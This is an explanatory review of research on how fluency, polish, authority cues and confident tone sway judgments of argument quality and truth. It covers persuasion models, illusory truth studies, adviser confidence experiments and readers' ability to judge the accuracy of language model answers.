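# How Fluency, Polish and Authority Affect Judgments of Argument Quality

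## What are fluency, polish and authority cues, and why do readers use them?

A *cue* is a feature of a text or its source that readers use to judge quality without checking the content. Examples include how easily the text reads, how sure the author sounds, how technical the page looks, and whose name is on it. Readers deciding whether to believe an argument respond to these cues as well as to the reasoning. Most of the theory about cues comes from the psychology of persuasion, whose two standard accounts date from around 1980. Cues matter wherever people have to judge more writing than they can check.

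Take an argument about road safety. A hesitant council employee might write:

> We put cameras at the ten junctions that had the most crashes last year. Those junctions had fewer crashes this year. So I think the cameras probably helped, though I'm not really sure.

A consultant might write:

> Automated enforcement at the ten junctions with the highest baseline incidence delivered a clear year-on-year reduction in collisions. The data demonstrate the effectiveness of the intervention.

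Both versions rest on the same facts and have the same flaw. Crash counts go up and down partly by luck, and a junction that tops the list in one year probably had some bad luck that year. Its count would tend to fall the next year even without a camera, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. To learn whether the cameras did anything, the council would have to look at equally bad junctions that got none. The consultant's version doesn't fix this flaw, and if anything it is worse, because it claims more on the same evidence. A reader who still finds it more convincing has responded to a cue.

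*Fluency*, or processing fluency, is the felt ease of reading or understanding something. Legible type, short words and familiar phrasing increase it. *Polish* means signs of professional production, such as an assured tone, technical vocabulary, tidy layout, and apparent rigor like equations. *Authority* comes from the author's name, credentials or institution. A professor's signature under the consultant's paragraph would add it. These cues overlap, but increasing one can reduce another. "Highest baseline incidence" sounds more expert than "the most crashes" but is harder to read, so the consultant's rewrite gained polish and probably lost some fluency.

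### Why readers lean on cues

To check the camera argument, a reader has to think of regression to the mean, look up crash counts for earlier years and find comparable junctions without cameras. Noticing that the author sounds like an expert takes almost no effort. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) described how relying on such cues saves effort but leads to more errors. Readers accept some conclusions they would have rejected on closer reading, and reject some they would have accepted.

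Readers use cues partly out of laziness, but also because nobody can check everything they read. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, cite the view that trying to may be irrational, because the effort would crowd out the rest of life. Cues are also often informative. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, argue that people learn the rules behind them from experience. Because experts tend to be right, for example, people learn to infer that the next expert is probably right too. Other such rules are "consensus implies correctness" and "argument length equals argument strength." People sometimes apply these rules on purpose and are sometimes swayed by them without noticing.

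### Two accounts of persuasion

In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, *elaboration* means how carefully a person thinks about the information that bears on an issue, including by relating the arguments to what they already know. When elaboration is high, people take the central route, and whether they change their minds depends mostly on the arguments. When it is low, they take the peripheral route, and any change depends mostly on cues. Petty and Cacioppo define a peripheral cue as something in the situation that can shift an attitude without the person having to process the arguments. This definition applies whether or not the cue is good evidence.

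Elaboration needs both motivation and ability. Someone who could check an argument but has no reason to bother will rely on cues, if anything persuades them at all. Someone who badly wants the right answer but is distracted or lacks the background knowledge may have to rely on shortcuts such as the credibility of the source. Petty and Cacioppo also expect that opinions formed from cues fade sooner, give way more easily to counterarguments and predict behavior less well than opinions formed through elaboration.

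A reader can follow the words of a text and still take the peripheral route rather than the central one. Petty and Cacioppo compare this reader to a student who has not studied for a multiple-choice exam. The student can understand every question and still pick "b" because the last two answers were "c".

Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model starts from the same contrast under different names. *Systematic* processing is careful attention to all the available information, and *heuristic* processing is the use of simple learned rules triggered by a cue. The model's distinctive feature is a stopping rule. People want to spend as little effort as possible, but they also want to feel sure enough for the purpose at hand. Chaiken and Ledgerwood call that desired level of confidence the sufficiency threshold. A reader applies the simple rules first and stops if they raise confidence to the threshold.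 If they don't, the reader, if able, reads carefully until confidence reaches it. So a convincing cue can end the checking early, and higher stakes or a new doubt can restart it.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who argue for a single route, note that both models posit two qualitatively different ways of being persuaded, and that in both, arguments have more influence when conditions promote thinking about them. The models differ more over what happens when a reader is thinking hard. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that the elaboration likelihood model treats the two routes as mutually exclusive, whereas their own model lets both run at once. This somewhat overstates the difference, since Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum along which cues become *relatively* less important. But Chaiken's group did draw out the implication that a cue can bias careful reading as well as replace it, which matters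 a good deal for expert readers.

Chaiken and Maheswaran tested this in 1994 with an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Participants read a favorable product description that supposedly came either from *Consumer Reports*, a credible source, or from a Kmart promotional pamphlet. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Participants who thought their opinion hardly counted relied on the source and ignored the arguments. Those who thought it mattered judged clearly strong and clearly weak descriptions mainly on content, and on content alone when it conflicted with the source. When the description was ambiguous, though, the source influenced these motivated participants' own thoughts about the product, even though they read carefully. Real arguments on hard questions probably resemble the ambiguous description more often than the clear ones.

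Chaiken and Ledgerwood note that a person with a position to defend may pick whichever rule supports it, such as "experts can be trusted" when an expert agrees and "outsiders are unreliable" when the expert disagrees.

Readers of research are often willing to check an argument but unable to. In peer review, journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge a manuscript before publication. These reviewers usually want to get it right, but they have limited time and seldom redo the study. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce fluent technical prose on request, whether or not the reasoning in it is sound. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, includes questions with no clear test of success, so even a motivated specialist may have no direct way to check an answer.

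### Isolating a cue

If reviewers give better scores to better-written papers, the writing may not be the cause. People who think carefully may also write carefully, so reviewers could be responding only to the thinking. To test whether the writing itself has an effect, a researcher needs a *content-fixed experiment*, which varies only the presentation or source of a text, keeps its substance the same, and randomly assigns readers to versions.

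*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) provides a clean example of an authority cue. The experimenters played 145 University of Missouri undergraduates a recorded speech proposing that seniors pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. The same man recorded every version. The experimenters told some students that the speech was based on a report by a local high school class, and told others that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education under a Princeton professor. They also varied whether the eight arguments were strong or weak, and whether the exams would start the next year or in ten years.

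When the exams were ten years off, students who heard the weak arguments averaged 0.25 on a standardized scale of support if the speech was attributed to the commission, and −0.64 if it was attributed to the high school class. Students who heard no speech averaged −0.18. The words and the voice were identical, so the difference must have come from the label. When the exams might start the next year, the averages were −0.38 and −0.58, a gap too small to distinguish from chance, and the quality of the arguments mattered much more.

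In the same data, students rated the speaker's qualifications on an 11-point scale at 6.8 under the expert label and 5.7 under the other label. They rated him at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, so the quality of the arguments affected his rating more than the label did. This is why researchers need to hold the content fixed. Otherwise, when listeners agree with speakers they consider qualified, researchers can't tell whether the speaker's apparent qualifications made the arguments persuasive or the arguments made the speaker seem qualified.

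In Chaiken's first 1980 experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who did not expect to discuss the topic later responded to his likability, while those who did responded to the number of arguments. That fits the theory, but direct tests of whether expecting a discussion changed each factor's influence gave weak results (p = .24 and .25). A second experiment found a significant result for the combined pattern. Petty and colleagues also pointed out that the number of arguments can itself work as a cue, since a student can notice that there are six arguments without thinking about any of them.

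In *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?* (2015), Kerr, Schultz and colleagues repeated a well-known 1983 test of the elaboration likelihood model, in which students judged a disposable razor from advertisements with strong or weak arguments and famous or unknown endorsers. They tested 673 students in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and reproduced 3 of 27 findings. This is a poor result for the model, but part of it reflects materials that no longer worked. Only 36 percent of the American and Australian students recognized the celebrities, compared with 94 percent in the original study. Students in those two countries also found the "strong" arguments no more persuasive than the weak ones, so the experiment could not show which of them paid attention to argument strength. Students in the United Kingdom did perceive a difference, and strong arguments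 improved their attitudes, although the endorser effect was reversed.

Kerr and colleagues also note a concern in Johnson and Eagly's 1989 meta-analysis that only researchers with ties to Petty and Cacioppo were getting the predicted pattern. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis, summarized in Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, pooled 134 effects and broadly confirmed the central prediction. Together, these findings probably mean that argument quality does count for more when people think harder, and that any single experiment on the point is fragile.

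In nearly all of this work, "strong" arguments are the ones that drew favorable thoughts from students in a pretest, and nobody established that they were correct. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that the label mixes up how strong an argument is with how favorable its content is. The classic studies therefore provide a lot of evidence about what changes people's minds but rather little about whether readers can catch an error.

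### When using a cue is a mistake

An experiment that holds content fixed can show that a cue changed readers' judgments. Whether readers were wrong to use the cue depends on its *cue validity*, which is how well it separates sound work from unsound work in a given setting. If sound papers are much more common among the polished papers in a pile than among the rough ones, polish has high validity there, and a reader with no time to check does well to rely on it. If sound papers are equally common in both groups, its validity is zero. Polish can therefore be decent evidence at one journal and worthless at another, and its validity can change when polish becomes easy to produce. Readers never observe validity directly, so they go by how reliable they *believe* a cue to be, and that belief may be out of date.

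Using an informative cue in proportion to the information it carries is easy to confuse with giving it too much weight. A 1998 experiment by Darke and colleagues, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, illustrates both. Students learned that 80 percent of their fellow students supported, or opposed, comprehensive exams, according to a poll of either ten people or a thousand. Students whom the exams would affect gave more weight to the large poll, which is roughly proportionate use of the cue. Students with nothing at stake were as persuaded by the poll of ten as by the poll of a thousand. A poll of ten carries a little information about student opinion, but these students gave it too much weight.

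In the remaining situation, people use an uninformative cue. Chaiken's study comes close to this. Students with little at stake agreed more with the administrator when he had said nice things about undergraduates, even though whether he enjoys working with them has almost no bearing on whether a university should adopt a trimester system.

"Reviewers favor famous authors" could describe any of these. The difference matters when deciding whether to hide a cue, because hiding an informative cue that people overweight throws away some information, unlike hiding a useless one.

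### Clarity as a merit

Readers can use clarity as a cue, but it is also a real virtue. Petty and Cacioppo list a message's comprehensibility among the factors that determine whether a person can think through its arguments, and they expect impartial scrutiny to make good arguments look better and specious ones look worse. Clear writing therefore helps readers find mistakes. The council employee's phrase, "the ten junctions that had the most crashes last year", nearly reveals the flaw, while the same fact is much easier to miss in the consultant's "highest baseline incidence".

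A reviewer can reasonably give a paper extra credit for clarity if the score measures how useful the paper is to its readers. It is a mistake, though, to treat ease of reading as evidence that the conclusion is true. To keep the two apart, a reviewer can judge separately how easy the argument was to follow and how likely it is to be correct, then ask whether a rewrite that left every premise and inference alone would change the second judgment. A clearer rewrite of the camera argument should make it easier to follow. If the rewrite changes the reviewer's estimate of correctness at all, it should lower it, because the flaw is easier to see.

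## Does text that is easier to read seem more true?

Text seems somewhat truer to people who have read it before, but making it easier to see probably has little or no effect. Although psychologists have often treated these as two cases of one effect, driven by processing fluency, they now have far better evidence for repetition than for legibility.

### How ease could pass for truth

In 1977, Hasher and colleagues ran the first experiment on repetition, using statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals." Someone who read that sentence ten minutes ago will probably read it more smoothly the second time. Sharper print or simpler words might also help. The reader notices the ease but not its cause. Sentences are also easier to read when they fit what the reader already knows or what many other people have said, and those are decent reasons to believe them. A reader who can't tell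 these causes apart may attribute the ease to the statement itself and rate it as truer.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, call this the dominant explanation. One of their referees objected, in the published *Peer Review File*, that an early draft made inferring truth from fluency sound like a mistake in every case. The referee wrote that ease does go along with coherence, consensus and agreement with one's own knowledge. People go wrong when they mistake the effect of, say, a legible font for one of these. The inference should therefore weaken once a reader notices why the text feels easy. Someone who thinks "this feels familiar because I saw it a minute ago" has little reason to count the familiarity as evidence of truth.

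Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give the usual explanation for why people take ease as a sign of truth. Ease and truth often go together outside the laboratory, so people learn to use ease as a cue to truth, just as they learn to use other cues.

This learning account requires that true statements be easier to process, on average, than false ones. There are some reasons to think they are. People tend to seek out reliable friends and newspapers, so a claim they have met before is more likely to be true than one they haven't, as Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) point out in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. True statements may also match memory better. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, give the example of someone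 who knows that nocturnal animals sleep during the day. A sentence that says so brings the fact to mind easily, while one that says they sleep at night overlaps less with the memory and also requires the reader to notice the conflict. Their statistical models of people's answers suggested, in some data sets, that participants retrieved what they knew less often for false statements. This support is indirect, since the models estimate retrieval rather than ease of reading.

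If people learned to associate ease with truth, new experience should be able to reverse the association. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast* (2015) reports two experiments that taught participants to associate ease with falseness. The reversal was harder to produce with repetition than with color contrast, perhaps because people get much more practice with repetition in everyday life.

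Repetition might also make a statement seem true without depending much on a feeling of ease. According to the *referential theory*, which Ye and colleagues describe as compatible with the fluency account, a statement seems true when the ideas it refers to are present in memory and fit together. Reading once about lithium and lightness strengthens the connection between them, so they fit together better when the statement is read again. Both accounts predict an effect of repetition, but only the fluency account explains why sharper print would make a claim more believable.

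### Repetition

In the 1977 experiment, participants judged the truth of statements in three separate sessions. Some statements were repeated in the later sessions, and participants rated these as truer each time, whether or not they were true. Most later experiments are shorter and have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read statements or do a task with them, such as rating how interesting they are. Researchers usually pick statements that few people would know to be true or false. In the test phase, participants judge the truth of the old statements mixed with new ones. The *illusory truth effect* is the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer, and researchers measure it by comparing the ratings of old and new statements.

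Ye and colleagues pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by a little over a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.37, 95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which counts as a small effect.

Ye and colleagues' estimate was 0.57 before they corrected for small studies, according to their supplementary information. Small studies had reported larger effects than big ones, which tends to happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Ye and colleagues also cite a review in which a suspiciously high 96 percent of studies on the effect reported statistically significant results. The correction is rough when results vary this much, so the corrected estimate of 0.37 is a better guess than 0.57 but not a precise one. They rated only 43 of the 182 studies as having a low risk of bias, mostly because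 the other researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but those 43 did not show a significantly different effect.

The effect was 0.41 for plain statements but only 0.17 for news headlines, possibly because people are already wary of headlines on social media. Repetition raised the perceived truth of false statements about as much as that of true ones. Paraphrases worked at least as well as exact repetitions, so familiar letterforms can't be the whole explanation, although only 16 effect sizes bear on this. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

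Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that repetition increased a statement's perceived truth much less, though still significantly, when participants had first read it as a question. A question contains nearly all the same words and ideas but doesn't assert them. If ease of reading were all that mattered, questions should have worked almost as well, so part of the effect probably depends on having first seen the claim asserted.

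### Legibility

Reber and Schwarz tested ease of reading more directly in 1999. They varied the color contrast of statements, and participants were more likely to judge the easier-to-read ones true, as Calio, Musch and Nadarevic recount. The study became a standard demonstration that ease alone, without repetition, makes a statement seem truer. But the effect was tiny, at 0.13 standard deviations (d = 0.13), about a third of the corrected figure for repetition.

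In 2008 Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported that color contrast affects how true a statement seems when the contrast changes unexpectedly. A reader who has struggled through several faint statements notices that a clear one is easier to read, and may take that ease as a sign of truth. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to replicate this finding in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They had some participants calibrate their screen colors first, and varied how many statements in a row appeared in high or low contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the higher contrast did make reading easier. But neither the contrast itself nor an unexpected switch in contrast affected their truth ratings. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the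 effect of color contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

This is fairly strong evidence against the simple view that any gain in ease makes a claim a little more believable, but larger gains might still matter. Ye and colleagues' referee pointed out that comparing contrast with repetition tells us about *types* of fluency only if both produce the same amount of felt ease. Faint print may slow readers only slightly, and they can see that it made the sentence hard to read. Still, these experiments provide little evidence that a legible font makes a report more credible.

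### Does knowledge protect readers?

Repeating a statement can make it seem more true even to people who know it is false. Researchers had long assumed that repetition works only on statements people are unsure about, so repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" should not persuade someone who knows that the Pacific is larger. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this assumption using statements, half of which concerned facts that participants could be expected to know. Repetition raised the truth ratings of these too. Early studies of this kind measured knowledge after the repetition, so the repetition might have altered participants' answers. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, measured knowledge beforehand and still found the effect.

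Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how a person judges a statement. Let K be the probability that the person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that they answer "true" because the statement feels fluent, and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If knowledge comes first, people accept a falsehood only when retrieval fails:

P("true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

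If fluency comes first, people accept a fluent statement whatever they know, and knowledge helps only with the rest:

P("true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose, for illustration, that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2, that G is 0.5, and that the reader has a 90 percent chance of retrieving the relevant fact. Repetition then raises the chance of accepting the falsehood from 5.5 to 6 percent in the knowledge-first model, and from 14.5 to 24 percent in the fluency-first model. For a reader who knows nothing about the subject, the chance rises from 55 to 60 percent in both models. The models' predictions therefore differ most for statements that people are very sure are false.

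The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better, which suggested that people often fail to use what they know. In December 2025, Shechter and Klauer identified two problems with the original knowledge-first model. It contained a redundancy that made it impossible to estimate its fluency and guessing parameters separately from any data, and it assumed that people retrieve knowledge as readily for false statements as for true ones. After they fixed both problems, the two models fitted seven existing data sets about equally well. The 2015 study also used a low threshold for knowledge, since a falsehood could count as "known" if 60 percent of a separate group of people had answered it correctly.

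Shechter and Klauer had 198 people judge whether true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods were true. Repetition increased "true" answers by d = 0.37 for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these answers, but the fluency-first model did not.

In a second experiment, 126 German students saw a hint before each statement. For the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, for instance, the helpful hint was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Helpful hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than its rival, but this time neither fit well.

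Knowing the facts well probably reduces the effect without eliminating it, and the partial knowledge most people have of most subjects may not reduce it at all. Shechter and Klauer tested online workers and students on general facts, so their results don't show how much more the effect would shrink with professional expertise.

### Judging accuracy at first reading

What people do when they first encounter a statement seems to matter more than warnings when they judge it. In Ye and colleagues' data, the effect was 0.47 when participants had only read or heard the statements, 0.42 when they had done some unrelated task with them, and 0.10 when they had judged whether each statement was true. The confidence interval for the last figure includes zero.

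In Bell and colleagues' first experiment, 527 people read 60 claims about products from invented brands, did some arithmetic, and then rated the truth of those claims and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated claims as truer. In the second experiment, 519 people did the same tasks but also rated the truth of each claim when they first read it. They later rated the repeated and new claims as about equally true. Because these were separate experiments, people were not randomly assigned to read or to judge, but the pooled results show the same pattern.

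Bell and colleagues also labeled some claims as advertising and others as the findings of scientific studies. People who had only read the claims later gave both kinds about the same ratings, while those who had judged them at first reading rated the advertising claims slightly lower. One explanation is that people who judge a claim mentally tag it as "true" or "false", and can sometimes recall that tag later instead of relying on how the claim feels.

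Such tags seem to fade, since Bell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the effect returned after a week. Fading may also explain why the 1977 participants, who judged truth from the start, still rated repeated statements as truer in later sessions.

The evidence on general warnings is mixed. Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from telling people that some statements might be false, but *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) found that warnings given at first reading reduced how much repetition raised truth ratings. More specific information seems to help more. When people learned during the exposure phase that particular statements were false, or came from an unreliable source, they later rated those statements as slightly less true than new ones on average. Labels that said only "false" did not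 reliably help, but that result rests on only five effect sizes.

All this concerns the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. A reader can lose that bias without getting better at telling which statements are true.

### Needlessly long words

Daniel Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) comes closer to how people read ordinary prose. Many students admit to using complicated words to seem intelligent, and Oppenheimer tested whether this works. In one experiment, he took essays from graduate school applications and replaced ordinary words with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. The longer the words, the less well readers thought of the applicants. In another, readers saw one of two translations of a passage by Descartes. Those who read the more complex translation judged the author less intelligent, even when they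 knew he was Descartes. When Oppenheimer instead simplified a dissertation abstract full of long words, its author seemed more intelligent.

Replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus can make prose clumsy and change its meaning, so these experiments held content only roughly constant. Readers may have been penalizing bad word choice as well as difficulty. Oppenheimer avoided this problem by changing only the font, and a hard-to-read font also made the author seem less intelligent. His last experiment tested what happens when readers can see why a text is hard to read. When the printer seemed to be low on toner, readers overcorrected for the difficulty and rated the author as more intelligent.

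Oppenheimer's readers penalized needless complexity, but technical terms can still impress readers who take them as a sign of expertise. His readers were also judging the author, and someone can think a writer is clever without believing the conclusion.

Most research on judgments of truth uses isolated sentences. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) note in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* that most studies use sets of trivia statements, and 309 of Ye and colleagues' 366 effect sizes come from plain statements. Only 12 concern opinions or marketing claims. A participant who reads that lithium is the lightest metal can check it only against memory, so a vague feeling of ease may well decide the answer. An argument supplies premises and steps that a reader can inspect, and easier wording may make a bad one easier to spot, as in the camera example. But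 a long report can state its conclusion in the summary, the introduction and the discussion, and by the third time the conclusion may feel established. Experiments on single sentences can't show which of these effects matters more.

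## Does a confident tone make a claim more credible?

A confident speaker usually seems more credible than a hesitant one, at least until listeners learn that the speaker was wrong. The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of taking a speaker's expressed certainty as a sign of knowledge. In most experiments on it, advisers or witnesses state how sure they are, so researchers can vary the certainty while keeping the claim the same. Readers can make the same inference from the tone of a written argument, including one written by a language model.

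### When certainty carries information

Trusting confident claims more is reasonable if people are surer when they know more. Suppose half of a group of advisers know their subject and are right 90 percent of the time, while the other half guess and are right 50 percent of the time. If only the knowledgeable advisers sound sure, a confident claim has a 90 percent chance of being right. If the guessers sound equally sure, the chance falls to 70 percent, the average for the whole group, and a listener can no longer use tone to judge which claims are more likely to be right.

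People who are guessing have good reason to sound sure when doing so has no downside for them and nobody traces errors back to them. Many advisers are sincerely overconfident, but Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that some may knowingly overstate their certainty because they expect clients to reward it. Some research suggests that clients do, for example by choosing advisers who give more precise estimates.

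An eyewitness's expression of certainty can be good evidence or nearly worthless, depending on where it came from. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness confidence can predict accuracy of identifications, researchers find*, a highly confident identification is likely to be accurate if the police follow good procedures, such as putting only one suspect in the lineup and having it run by someone who doesn't know who the suspect is. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a witness may hesitantly pick someone out, hear from an officer that it was clearly the right decision, and sound surer the next time anyone asks. The jury then hears sincere certainty that owes a lot to the officer's remark.

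### A preference for overconfident forecasters

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would go up. Both advisers predicted the same direction for every stock and were right about 18 of them. One was reasonably well *calibrated*, meaning that when he said 65 percent, he was right about 65 percent of the time. The other added about 15 points of confidence, so he would say 80 percent. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reported that two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident one. The students also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence affected how many stocks they thought he had called correctly.

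The students may have preferred overconfident advisers because those advisers' forecasts were closer to the truth on most stocks. Suppose one adviser says 75 percent every time, the other says 90 percent, and both are right about the same 18 stocks out of 24. The second adviser is closer to the truth on those 18 stocks, but he is so much further off on the other six that his average squared error is slightly worse (0.21 against 0.19). A student who compares the advisers one stock at a time would find the overconfident one more accurate three times out of four. Price and Stone also raised the possibility that students liked the extreme forecasts because they were easier to tell apart. The students' preference therefore doesn't show that they ignored accuracy.

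### What happens when errors come to light

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that confidence can make a witness less credible. In the first of their two experiments, described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript, in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness wrongly said that a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony didn't include this error, but less credible when it did.

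In the second experiment, 103 people compared a confident and an uncertain witness who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident one more at first, but the uncertain one more after learning that both had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day. The samples were small, with about a dozen students per transcript in the first experiment, but later work with other tasks found much the same pattern. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy.

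In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) examined what happens when such evidence is hard to get. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and earned lottery tickets for accuracy. Each participant could revise the guess after getting advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers averaged 95 percent confidence and others 30 percent. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong.

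In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. They later rated their advisers on competence, reliability and similar qualities. Confident advisers got higher ratings than cautious ones when they had been right (4.00 against 3.67), but lower ratings when they had been wrong (2.23 against 2.84). However, how far participants moved their guesses toward the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence made no significant difference.

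In the second study, 377 participants got free feedback on their adviser's accuracy, got no feedback, or could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. The table shows how far they moved toward the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
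| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The gap under free feedback is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two are not. Sah and colleagues analyzed each condition separately, so comparisons between rows are rougher than those within a row. People can apparently be wary of a confident stranger and still take the advice. Without feedback, they rated confident advisers only slightly more credible than less confident ones (3.54 against 3.20) but followed their advice much more closely.

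When feedback was for sale, 53 percent of the people with a cautious adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one. Whether the adviser was right made no difference to how often people bought it. This is probably the most worrying result for anyone who reviews arguments, because it means that confidence can keep an error from being discovered. It also fits the stopping rule in Chaiken's model, in which people stop checking once they feel sure enough.

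People don't always turn against a confident person who proves to have performed poorly. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose between two potential partners for a task. Half read statements in which one candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round and the other expected to have scored below average. The rest watched videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round, but one sat expansively and spoke boldly while the other hunched and spoke softly. At first, just over two thirds of each group picked the confident candidate. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, 60 percent of those who had read the statements picked the cautious candidate, while 67 percent of those who had watched the videos still picked the confident one. A replication with 201 people produced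 nearly the same result.

Reading a statement and watching a video differ in many ways, but Tenney and colleagues explain the result by deniability. A candidate who leans back in a chair hasn't claimed anything that a test score could refute. In a later experiment, the confident candidate did lose out when the confident manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be checked. A written argument can also sound assured without making a checkable statement of certainty. If deniability works the same way in prose, an author who writes "we are 95 percent sure that crashes will fall next year" takes a greater risk than the consultant who wrote that the data "demonstrate the effectiveness of the intervention".

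### Does hedging cost an author credibility?

Scientific authors adjust how certain they sound with *hedges*, which weaken their commitment to a claim ("may", "suggests"), and *boosters*, which strengthen it ("clearly", "shows"). Sah and colleagues list writers of scholarly articles among the people who must decide how much confidence to attach to their conclusions. A hedge can lower a reader's belief in the finding or their opinion of the author. If the evidence is weak, readers are right to believe the finding less, but they would be wrong to think less of the author, because that would punish authors for being accurate about their uncertainty.

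In the weight-guessing studies, cautious advisers lost little standing when people could see that they were right. In the first study, they got significantly lower ratings than confident advisers, but in the free-feedback condition of the second, the difference was negligible (4.27 against 4.41). *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people inclined to reflective thinking rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more between predictions. Varying it makes sense as a sign of expertise, since someone who is equally sure of everything probably isn't distinguishing strong evidence from weak.

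The same reasoning should apply to a paper. Readers can tell which result to rely on if the author writes "shows" about one and "may" about another, but not if the author hedges every sentence. However, the experiments behind this reasoning involved stocks, products and sports, and journal readers are so used to hedges that they may barely notice them. They also seldom find out whether a finding held up, because checking it takes a lot of work. An author who drops the hedges therefore probably gains some influence in the short run. The author may not have chosen to drop them, though. *From 'May' to 'Is' (2026)* describes how language models can distort the certainty of a claim when they rewrite it.

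### What readers think language models know

A language model can write "I am sure" before a guess as easily as before a well-known fact. To find out how well readers can tell the difference, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

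Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with each model's *internal confidence*, a probability computed from the model's calculations that users normally don't see. They scored both by the chance of rating a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. Internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60.

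People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, which may be partly because of how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They wanted the models' internal confidence to vary widely, and on the resulting set GPT-3.5 was right 55 percent of the time and PaLM 2 only 50 percent. A participant who expected a model to do as well as it does on easier questions would have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were right, but most participants lacked the knowledge to judge for themselves. They went along with the model's answer 82 percent of the time, and when they changed it, they were right less often than the model.

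In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations at three lengths, worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Readers' confidence rose with both the stated certainty and the length of the explanation. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the stated certainty. Longer explanations did not make readers any better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones).

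The longer versions differed in content as well as confidence. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. So some readers saw a physics error as well as an expression of doubt. The nine-word versions avoid this problem, because "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" differ only in expressed certainty.

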